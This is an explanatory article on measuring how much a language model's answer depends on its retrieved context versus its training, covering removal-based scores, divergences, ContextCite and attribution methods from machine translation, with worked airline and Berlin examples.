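# Input reliance and prior reliance as a runtime signal of unfaithful model outputs

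## What do input reliance and prior reliance mean?

Input reliance is the degree to which a language model's output depends on its context, which is all the material it receives at run time, such as instructions, documents, images, and results from software tools. Prior reliance is the degree to which the output comes from what the model learned in training. The prior, also called parametric knowledge, is what the trained model would produce without the context in question.

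The distinction matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches documents and places them in the context so that the model can answer from them. Companies that build these systems want answers that follow their documents, but do not always get them. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, open with an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about claiming a bereavement fare after travelling. In their retelling, the chatbot said the customer had 90 days. The airline had no such rule and refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia held it liable for the misinformation. Measuring reliance during the conversation might show whether the chatbot garbled a policy page or produced a plausible rule from training, which cannot be determined from the reply alone.

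### Weights, context and the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. For example, after "The capital of Germany is", the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" an even lower one. The cities in this example come from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

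The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms, the form that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the context, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, and the function P depends on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the training text, so a sentence that occurs often in that text tends to get a high probability even when no document in the context contains it. The model also uses its weights when it copies from a document, since it learned to copy in training. Reliance on the document and reliance on memory are therefore matters of degree, with no switch inside the model between the two.

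A model can produce the same sentence from its input or from what it learned in training. Suppose a RAG system fetches a page containing the words "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model may have drawn the answer from the page, or may have produced it from training and then cited a page that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text and citation either way. This situation is not unusual, because document collections for retrieval often overlap with training data. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that no monitor that looks only at the output can distinguish the two sources when they lead to the same words. The paper's own method compares the model's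 internal activations with and without the document, but it detects only whether the document was probably in the training data, not which source a particular answer came from.

### Reliance as a counterfactual

An output's text does not show where it came from, so researchers define reliance by how the output would differ under other conditions. Input reliance is how much the output, or its probability, would change if someone removed or altered all or part of the context. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an answer about an airline's refund deadline has probability 0.90 with the policy page in the context and 0.001 without it. Its input reliance is high. If the answer "Berlin" has probability 0.99 with a page about Germany in the context and 0.97 without it, its input reliance on that page is low.

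The definition doesn't specify which part of the context to change or what to replace it with. Deleting the user's question would alter almost any answer and show very little, so a test of reliance on documents keeps the question and changes only the documents. The choice of replacement can affect the result considerably, so a measurement of input reliance means little unless the reader knows which replacement the researchers used. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a figure such as a date, replaced that figure throughout the retrieved passages with a false one, and asked the model the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the context if the model gave the false figure, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded roughly a fifth of the records because the answers did neither. With Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model,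 4.6% of answers came from memory by this test when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

Input reliance and prior reliance need not add up to 100%, so an answer with 20% input reliance does not necessarily have 80% prior reliance. In the Berlin example, removing the page changes little because the prior is sufficient without it, but the page may be sufficient too. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed figure without any passages for 220 of the claims. A removal test would tend to give those claims low input reliance. Yet when the passages contained an edited figure, the model followed the edit in 191 of the 220 cases, so the context usually determined the answer even though the prior could have supplied one.

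Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue on these grounds that context and prior need two axes. They distinguish several ways in which the sources can combine:

- In a supportive case both point to the same answer.
- In a complementary case each supplies a piece. A document might give the airport a flight leaves from, say, while the prior supplies the country that the airport is in.
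- In a conflicting case they point to different answers and the model gives one of them. This is what other researchers call a knowledge conflict.
- In an irrelevant case the context has no bearing on the question and the answer rests on the prior.
- There is also a residual category in which both sources agree and the model produces something else anyway.

A single scale from "context" to "prior" describes the conflicting case well enough, but it cannot represent the complementary case, where both kinds of reliance are high. The two sources also do not seem to occupy fixed, separate parts of the network. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that some components that promote the context in one kind of conflict have the opposite effect in another.

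### Two meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" has two uses in this literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input, which concerns whether an output reflects what the user supplied, from faithfulness to the model's own reasoning, and says that many researchers confuse them.

Here, an output is unfaithful if it contradicts, ignores or goes beyond the evidence or instructions in the context. Someone who knows nothing about the model can check this by comparing the output with the context. Being unfaithful is different from being false, because an answer can make a true claim that goes beyond the document, or faithfully repeat the document's error.

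The other use concerns explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish it from a plausible explanation, which only has to convince people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached any answer. Human approval is therefore not a test of this kind of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

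For reliance scores, the relevant property is attribution faithfulness, which is how well the scores match what happens when someone removes the parts of the context they refer to. This is a property of the score, so a faithful score can reveal an unfaithful output, and an unfaithful score doesn't mean the output is bad. The removal test is a proxy, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies can lead to different verdicts, which leaves validating faithfulness an open problem.

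### What caused an answer and what supports it

The word "attribution" is similarly ambiguous. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two uses of it. Researchers working on citations used it to mean finding a source that supports an output, while those working on training data used it to mean finding the training examples that influenced the model to produce that output. Worledge and colleagues named these corroborative and contributive attribution, respectively. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the model never encountered the page.

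In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) extended contributive attribution from training data to the context. They define context attribution as scoring each part of the context (usually a sentence in their work) by its influence on a particular output. They illustrate how this differs from citation with a model that misinterprets a fact. A corroborative method may find no source, because nothing in the context supports the mistaken statement, while a contributive method should identify the sentence that the model misinterpreted.

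A good citation arguably needs a document that supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets both conditions, and by their test up to 57% of citations failed the second. Abbas and colleagues, using a different test and different models, found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, and that in the larger models nearly all of those claims still carried citations. These differences suggest that the rate depends heavily on the model and the test, so it would be unwise to quote any one figure for RAG in general.

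### Four kinds of answer

Influence and support combine to give four cases. The examples in the table are about an imaginary airline whose assistant has the company's policy page in its context.

| | Context supports the output | Context does not support the output |
|---|---|---|
| **High input reliance** | *Read correctly.* The page allows 45 days for refund requests. The assistant answers 45 days. | *Misread.* The page allows 45 days for refunds and 90 for baggage claims. The assistant answers 90 days for refunds. |
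| **Low input reliance** | *Recalled but in agreement.* The page lists a passport as necessary for international flights. The assistant would have given that answer without the page. | *Evidence ignored.* The page rules out bereavement refunds after travel. The assistant offers one anyway, following a pattern common in its training text. |

The hypothesis under test is that low input reliance indicates that the model ignored evidence. Boer and colleagues propose a version of this as future work, in which a signal of where a RAG system's answer came from could reveal neglected evidence and trigger a check or a new search. The idea is attractive because measuring whether the documents affected the answer doesn't require an answer key.

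The signal can fail in the other cells. An answer that the model recalled, and that agrees with the page, has low input reliance and would raise a false alarm. The 191 claims that followed an edited passage suggest that many such answers would change if the airline changed its page. This weakens the argument that the alarm is still useful because the assistant might keep giving the old answer.

Misreading is the opposite problem. The input shaped the answer, so input reliance is high and a low-reliance alarm does not go off. Even irrelevant text can change an answer. Cheng and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), placed unrelated passages before questions that models could already answer, and the models abandoned the trained answer in over 60% of cases. Boer and colleagues found that relying on a misleading passage when the answer lay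 in the prior raised the risk of error by up to about 70%, whereas falling back on the prior when the answer lay in the passage raised it by about 30%. So in that experiment, the larger added risk came from the kind of mistake that a low-reliance alarm would miss.

### False alarms, missed cases and AUROC

The usefulness of the hypothesis depends on how often each of these failures happens. To see how researchers count them, suppose a detector gives six answers suspicion scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for lower input reliance. The two unfaithful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the four faithful ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A reviewer who checks every answer above 0.5 sees the ones at 0.9 and 0.7. The 0.7 is a false alarm, one out of four faithful answers, or 25%. The 0.4 is a missed case, one out of two unfaithful answers, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch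 both unfaithful answers, with the same false alarm. Raising it to 0.8 would remove the false alarm but still miss the unfaithful answer at 0.4.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one. The two unfaithful and four faithful answers here make eight pairs. The unfaithful answer at 0.9 outranks all four faithful ones and the one at 0.4 outranks three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how common unfaithful answers are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when they are rare.

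Abbas and colleagues scored several detectors on how well they identified answers that had come from memory. Their proposed method, which compares the model's predictions at the disputed figure with and without the passages, averaged 0.79 across six models. A conventional check, in which a separate model judges whether the passages support the claim, averaged 0.51. They attribute the check's low score to models citing passages that agree with their remembered answers. That explanation fits their experiment poorly, because they had removed the remembered figures from the passages, so no passage could agree with a remembered answer. It seems at least as likely that the checking models were bad at detecting a changed number.

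## How is reliance measured by removing the input?

The most direct way to measure input reliance is to take an answer that the model has already given and compute its probability twice, once with the context and once without it. The model does not have to write anything new. Each computation takes one forward pass, which is one run of the network over a text, and yields a probability for every token of the answer. The question stays in place both times, and the score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

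score = log P(y | q, c) − log P(y | q)

Here y is the answer, q is the question and c is the material under test, such as the documents from a search. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and 1 nat means the material made the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Zero means the material made no difference. A negative score means the material made the answer less likely, but the model gave it anyway.

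In information theory this quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability of two things occurring together with what it would be if they were independent:

PMI(y; c | q) = log [ P(y, c | q) / ( P(y | q) · P(c | q) ) ]

The probability of the pair, P(y, c | q), equals P(y | q, c) · P(c | q), so P(c | q) cancels and leaves the difference above. This means that nobody has to estimate how probable the documents themselves were. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this derivation for single tokens.

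Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, traces the contrast through earlier measures of faithfulness for summaries, dialogue and question answering. *LLM Microscope* (2025) applies the formula to the correct answer instead of the model's own, to measure how much a document helps. This variant needs an answer key, which a system in use does not have.

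### Three answers and their scores

Suppose the imaginary airline's assistant gives these answers in three separate conversations. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Probability with the policy page | Probability without it | Log difference | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45 days" for refunds, as the page states | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.4 nats | 0.58 |
| "Yes, you need a passport", as the page states | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 nats | 0.04 |
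| "90 days" for refunds, a figure that the page gives for baggage claims | 0.40 | 0.001 | 6.0 nats | 0.40 |

The page made the correct refund answer thirty times as likely, which gives a score of 3.4, the natural log of 30. The answer clearly depended on the page, though the score doesn't show that the page supports the answer.

The passport answer scores close to zero, but as in the Berlin example, the model may still have used the page. No page could have given this answer a high score. The answer already has probability 0.88 without the page, and a probability can't exceed 1, so it can gain at most log(1/0.88), or 0.13 nats.

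The misread figure is wrong but has the highest score of the three, because the model would almost never have given it without the page.

The plain difference in probability is larger for the correct refund answer than for the misread answer, at 0.58 against 0.40. The log difference is nearly twice as large for the misread answer, but this doesn't show that the misread answer is nearly twice as reliant on the page, because the log difference is very sensitive to how small the probability without the page was. If the misread answer's probability without the page had been 0.0001 instead of 0.001, it would have scored 8.3 nats, although the model would hardly ever have produced it without the page in either case.

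### Answers longer than one word

The log difference is a sum over the answer's tokens, so long answers can build up large scores. Bouke corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens, but averaging can hide a large effect on a small part of the answer. If an answer has ten tokens and the page affects only the number in it, by 3.4 nats, the average is 0.34. Averaging can also hide an unsupported sentence among well-supported ones.

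Bouke measured this effect on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Low scores identified the unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.745 when each sentence was scored by its own average, compared with 0.690 when every sentence was given the average of its whole answer. Sentence scores were also better on two other benchmarks.

A second difficulty is that the model still sees the earlier part of its answer after the context is removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the year of birth, so removing the document that contained the year may barely affect the second sentence. That sentence would then get a low score even though the information came from the document.

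The model that computes the probabilities does not have to be the one that wrote the answer. None of Bouke's six scoring models had written the RAGTruth answers, and their AUROCs ranged only from 0.717 to 0.745, although the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The method can therefore be used to check a commercial model that does not reveal its probabilities. However, the result then measures how much the scoring model depends on the document, and the model that wrote the answer may have depended on it more or less.

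### Comparing all possible answers

The log difference concerns only the answer that the model gave. A divergence compares the probabilities of all the answers it could have given, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σₐ P(a | q, c) · log [ P(a | q, c) / P(a | q) ]

The sum runs over every possible answer a, with each log difference weighted by that answer's probability when the document is present. If all answers other than the one given are treated as a single alternative, the divergences for the three airline answers are 1.7 nats for the correct refund period, 0.01 for the passport and 2.1 for the misread figure.

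*RePCS* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence as an alarm for RAG systems. It runs the model on the question with the retrieved passages and again on the question alone, then computes the KL divergence over the opening tokens of the output (64 in their timing tests). If the divergence is below a threshold, it flags the answer as memorised. Le and colleagues set the threshold at the 5th percentile of scores from 500 questions whose answers should have required the passages, so about 5% of such questions should raise a false alarm.

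Le and colleagues tested RePCS on 10,000 questions about wireless networks and report an AUROC of 0.918. But to catch 95% of the memorised cases, they had to accept false alarms on 35.8% of the others, which is above the 5% target. The labels are also indirect, because they record where an answer was available and not whether the model had learned it. Le and colleagues counted a question as memorised if its answer was in the benchmark's fixed database, and as clean if the answer depended on measurements they had added later.

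Le and colleagues support the method with a theorem that limits the divergence, but the limit does not hold in general. They treat the model's output as a mixture, with weight η on what the passages alone would suggest and weight 1 − η on the prior, and derive an upper limit of η²/(2(1 − η)). With a weight of 10%, that is less than 0.006 nats. But if the prior gives a word probability 0.001 and the passages alone would give it probability 1, the mixture gives it about 0.10. The KL divergence is then 0.37 nats, more than sixty times the limit. A passage with little weight can therefore still produce a noticeable divergence if it introduces something the prior made very unlikely.

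Le and colleagues describe the run without passages as a second decode, so each run appears to produce its own answer. "Berlin is the capital" and "The capital is Berlin" would then differ at almost every position even though they mean the same thing. Bouke avoids this problem by scoring one fixed answer both with and without the input.

Divergences did worse than the plain log difference in Bouke's tests, even with a fixed answer. Bouke tested two versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. On RAGTruth, they had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.61, compared with 0.745 for the log difference. They also did slightly worse than perplexity (0.66), which measures how improbable a text is and involves no comparison. One likely reason is that a divergence includes changes in the probabilities of words that the model could have used but didn't.

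### Persuasive contexts and susceptible questions

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, had used the same KL divergence a year before RePCS, for a different purpose. They wanted to know which contexts change a model's answers most, and which questions have answers that are easiest to change. They call the divergence the persuasion score of a context c for a question q, written ψ(c, q). The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

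χ(q) = Σ꜀ P(c) · ψ(c, q)

If half the contexts shift the answers by 2 nats and the other half by nothing, the susceptibility is 1 nat. Susceptibility also equals the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer when a context is present, H(A | q) − H(A | C, q), where H is entropy. This holds only if P(a | q) is the model's answer distribution averaged over all the contexts, which may differ from its distribution with no context.

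Du and colleagues computed both scores for Pythia, a family of open models, at six sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They wrote 122 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital is, and applied each kind to 100 entities, half real and half invented. Before each question they placed a statement such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz". At every model size, for at least 95% of the kinds of open question, statements that mentioned the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than those that did not.

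The results for susceptibility were weaker. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, questions about real entities were significantly less susceptible than questions about invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question and 61 of 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. This is the expected direction if a stronger prior reduces the influence of the context. But the correlation between susceptibility and how often an entity appeared near its answer in the training data was only −0.23.

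The persuasion score does not always track persuasion in the everyday sense. Du and colleagues compared statements that made the model adopt a new answer with statements that left its answer unchanged. The successful statements had significantly higher scores for 59% of open question types but only 34% of yes-or-no types. This may be partly because they used only next-token probabilities to save computation, so "New York" and "New Delhi" could look like the same answer because both start with "New".

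For monitoring, the persuasion score applies to a single exchange. The susceptibility score describes a question, and estimating it takes a large sample of contexts (Du and colleagues used 600 for each kind of question). The susceptibility score could still help in interpreting a low persuasion score, which is less surprising when hardly any context would have changed the answer.

KL also doesn't measure the direction of a shift. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5. A document that raises "Berlin" to 0.9 has the same persuasion score as one that lowers it to 0.1. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du et al., 2025) therefore proposes a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the model towards a chosen answer. Its simplest form is the change in that answer's probability, as in the last column of the table of airline answers,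 so the two documents would score +0.4 and −0.4 for "Berlin". Other forms also count movement to answers closer to the target. On a scale from 0 to 9, for instance, a shift from 3 to 7 counts as progress towards 9.

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B false statements about the official languages of countries. The scores were generally higher when the model adopted the false answer. Some statements greatly raised the probability of the false answer without making it the most likely one, so comparing only the final answers would have missed their influence.

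Comparing a model's token scores with and without the context can also be used to change what it writes. Context-aware decoding scores each candidate token both ways, then adds a multiple of the difference to the score with context, which favours tokens that the context makes more likely. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) makes a related correction to discourage generic words. It compares several stand-ins for the missing context, such as an empty text or a bare start-of-text marker, and finds that none is best on every task.

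### From the whole context to its parts

A score for the whole context does not locate the influence. The leave-one-out score does so by removing a single part at a time:

LOOᵢ = log P(y | q, c) − log P(y | q, c without part i)

In the earlier example, the model misread its input and answered 90 days. If removing the sentence about baggage claims lowers that answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.004, the sentence scores 4.6 nats. Removing the sentence about refunds, which gives the competing figure of 45 days, might raise the probability to 0.70, for a score of −0.6 nats. A reviewer would see from these two scores that the mistake came from the baggage sentence.

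Bouke divided each context into five chunks, found the one whose removal lowered a sentence's probability the most, and checked whether that chunk was useful to a reader. Three annotators reviewed 120 sentences that the documents supported, and judged that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly in 82.5%. They did not review unsupported sentences, where the chunk would have to explain an error. The leave-one-out drop detected unsupported sentences with an AUROC of about 0.71, slightly worse than removing the whole context.

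Removing text also shortens the context and shifts the position of what remains, so some of the change may have nothing to do with content. The method can also miss reliance on repeated information, because removing one of two sentences that state the same fact may change very little. It needs a forward pass for every part removed, so the number of passes grows with the length of the document. News articles in one common dataset average 32 sentences, while Wikipedia articles in another average 166 and have as many as 872. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) introduces approximations of the leave-one-out score that take less compute.

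### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many sentences at once and works out their separate effects afterwards. Much of the later work on context attribution builds on it or compares itself with it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the context into d sentences and make random ablations of it, keeping each sentence with probability one half. A vector v records each ablation, with vᵢ = 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not.
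2. Run the model on each ablated context and compute f(v), the probability of the original answer.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, g(v) = log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ].
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sentences present: ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero.
5. Use the weights w₁ to w_d as the attribution scores.

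The method uses logits because a linear formula can produce any number, including impossible probabilities such as 1.3, and logits have no upper or lower limit. Removing the whole page would shift the logit by 4.3 for the correct refund answer, 6.5 for the misread one and 0.45 for the passport answer. The passport answer's shift is larger than its 0.04 on the log-probability scale because logits magnify differences between probabilities close to 1. The two scales are almost identical for long answers, whose total probability is tiny.

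A weight of 2.3 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by about ten, regardless of which other sentences are present. This independence is a strong assumption, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend it with examples. In one, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. The formula fitted well after only 32 ablations.

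Thirty-two runs can be enough for 98 sentences because most of the sentences don't influence the answer. According to a standard result on sparse regression, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that influence the answer and d is the total. If k stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 200 increases the number of ablations needed by only about 15%.

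The assumption is weaker in other cases. When many sentences repeat the same fact, the answer may change only after all of them are removed, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John. Their scores for individual words predicted the effects of removal less well than their scores for sentences, perhaps because words depend more on one another.

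A weight's size means little except in comparison with other weights for the same answer. When a model summarized a news story about a gambling company, the highest sentence weight was 34.3. When the model was asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin had represented, the highest sentence weight in a long article about him was 0.04. That weight could be near zero because the model learned his party in training, or because the article mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered.

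### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests of attribution faithfulness. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens after removing the k parts with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log P(y | q, c) − log P(y | q, c without the k highest-scoring parts)

A larger drop means the method found more influential parts. This test depends only on which parts score highest, so the other scores could be arbitrary.

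The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of them. The researchers make a fresh set of random ablations, and for each one they add up the scores of the parts that remain. They then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. For example, suppose three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
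| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.02 |

The sums rank the ablations correctly except that the top two are swapped, which gives an LDS of 0.8. A perfect ordering would give 1.0, and scores unrelated to the effects would give about 0.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations and compared it with leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and textual similarity. They report that 32 ablations were enough to match or beat every alternative, and that more ablations could improve the results further. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.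 For k = 1, leave-one-out directly measures the drop used as the test score, so ContextCite can at best equal it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated both tests with newer models and three later methods. One was AttriBoT. Another, TracLLM, combines scores of the leave-one-out type with a search through long contexts. The third, TokenShapley, scores individual tokens by comparing the model's internal states. These are their results on HotpotQA:

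| Method | LDS, Llama-3-8B | Top-1 drop, Llama-3-8B | LDS, Qwen3-8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.87 | 41.7 | 0.87 | 45.2 |
| AttriBoT | 0.76 | 23.3 | 0.85 | 92.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.71 | 22.3 | 0.81 | 88.7 |
| TokenShapley | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.5 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS with every model on HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail, ranging from 0.77 to 0.97. This is good evidence that its scores predict the effects of removal, and that the result isn't limited to models from 2024. ContextCite was much less reliable at finding the single most influential part. With Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top-ranked part caused about twice the drop that removing ContextCite's did.

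Trinh and colleagues argue that both tests favour the methods that resemble them. ContextCite fits its weights to the effects of random ablations, and the LDS measures how well scores predict those effects. The top-1 drop similarly resembles leave-one-out. TokenShapley's low results may therefore partly reflect that it measures something else. Trinh and colleagues judged the methods by whether the model could still answer cybersecurity questions correctly when given only the top-scoring parts, or everything except those parts. TracLLM came first in seven of nine comparisons.

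Later work has changed how researchers choose ablations and use the results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the outcomes of earlier ablations to choose the next ones. In one of its comparisons, removing the top three parts reduced the log-probability by 0.917 per token, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite. These drops are averages per token, so they are not comparable with those in the table. *SelfCite* (2025) derives citations from ContextCite's weights.

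ContextCite has to fit a new formula for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead fit one formula for each model. It uses the model's attention weights, which the model computes anyway as it writes, to predict the effect of removing a part of the input. They used random ablations on training examples to learn how much weight to give each attention head, and the resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run many removals for every answer.

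## How is reliance read from inside the model?

Removal methods rerun the model on altered text. Other methods use values the model computes as it generates text, such as the activations in each layer and the attention weights on earlier tokens. These methods usually need less computation, but they require access to the model's internals, which is unavailable for most commercial models. They measure how much information passed from a sentence to an answer, which is not necessarily how much the answer would change without that sentence.

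### Relevance propagation in translation models

Some of the early work came from machine translation. A translation model produces each word from the source sentence and the translation so far, called the prefix. These models sometimes write fluent translations that have little connection to the source. The usual explanation was that the prefix had too much influence, but little direct evidence supported it. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore calculated how much of each prediction came from the source and how much from the prefix.

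They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Researchers originally designed LRP to find how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had adapted it to rank components of translation models. LRP starts from the model's score for the predicted word and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, so the total is the same in every layer:

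score = Σᵢ Rᵢ (last layer) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ (first layer)

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i. Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.8 received contributions of +3, +1 and −2 from three neurons in the layer below. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, so the first neuron gets 0.6, the second 0.2 and the third nothing. At the first layer, a word's share of the prediction is the sum of its neurons' relevances, and the source's share is the sum of the shares of all the source words. The total is set to 1, so the prefix's share is 1 minus the source's share.

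Voita and colleagues trained English–French models and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation got longer. It dropped sharply when they replaced the prefix with words from an unrelated French sentence, even if the false prefix was only one token. This fits the suspicion that a bad prefix can make a model use too little of its source.

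Standard training may encourage this because it shows the model only correct prefixes, never its own mistakes. Voita and colleagues compared it with minimum risk training, which scores the model's own whole translations. The model trained that way kept the highest source share when given a random prefix, and earlier work had found that the same training reduced hallucinations. Models trained on more sentence pairs (up to 30 million) also relied more on the source. More training does not necessarily increase reliance on the prior, since translation models also learn to use their input.

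The fixed total makes the shares easy to read, but there is no share for the prior. LRP divides the whole prediction between the source and the prefix, which are both text that the model reads. If a chatbot answered "Berlin" from memory, most of the relevance might still go to the words "capital" and "Germany" in the question.

The division also depends on the rule used. Voita and colleagues tried weighting positive and negative contributions equally, but dropped this version because the resulting patterns did not look reasonable. That is a judgement of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn is not evidence of faithfulness.

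*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists two operations in current language models that the original LRP rules did not cover: normalisation and the multiplication of attention weights by other values. A newer version, AttnLRP, handles both in a single backward pass, a run through the network from output to input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP while models that take images are producing their answers.

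### ALTI+ and the flow through attention layers

The second method from machine translation follows information through the attention layers, where it moves between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For each token it processes, a head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then computes a vector from each available token, multiplies each vector by its token's weight and adds up the results.

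A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the vector it multiplies may be tiny. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.1. In translation models, the marker at the end of the source sentence often gets most of the attention even though its vectors are close to zero.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by measuring how close each token's vector is to the layer's output. Its method, ALTI+, calculates this distance by adding up the absolute differences between the two vectors. Suppose the output is (3, 1), and two tokens supplied (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Their distances from the output are 1 and 3. ALTI+ subtracts these from the output's size, 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves 3 and 1, so the contributions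 are 75% and 25%.

ALTI+ traces a word through several layers by multiplying the contributions along each path and adding up the paths. If a source word contributes 50% of a vector in one layer, and that vector contributes 40% of another in the next layer, the word contributes 20% of the second vector along this path. ALTI+ can therefore show how much the source and the prefix each contribute to every predicted word, whereas Voita and colleagues had reported only averages over many sentences.

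Ferrando and colleagues found that the end marker contributed almost nothing despite receiving high attention weights. The more attention it got, the more information came from the prefix, so the model seems to attend to the marker when it doesn't need the source. They also compared the contributions with human judgements of which German and English words correspond in 508 sentence pairs. The contributions had an error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for raw attention weights. But the researchers acknowledge that agreement with human alignments does not show that a score is faithful to the model.

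Their test on hallucinations is closer to monitoring. They inserted an unknown-word marker into the prefix and looked for cases where a reasonable translation became almost unrelated to the correct one. In those cases the model largely ignored the source, and the source's share was low. But because the marker was in the prefix, it might have raised the prefix's share even where the translation stayed reasonable. Comparing hallucinations with translations that stayed reasonable despite the marker would provide stronger evidence.

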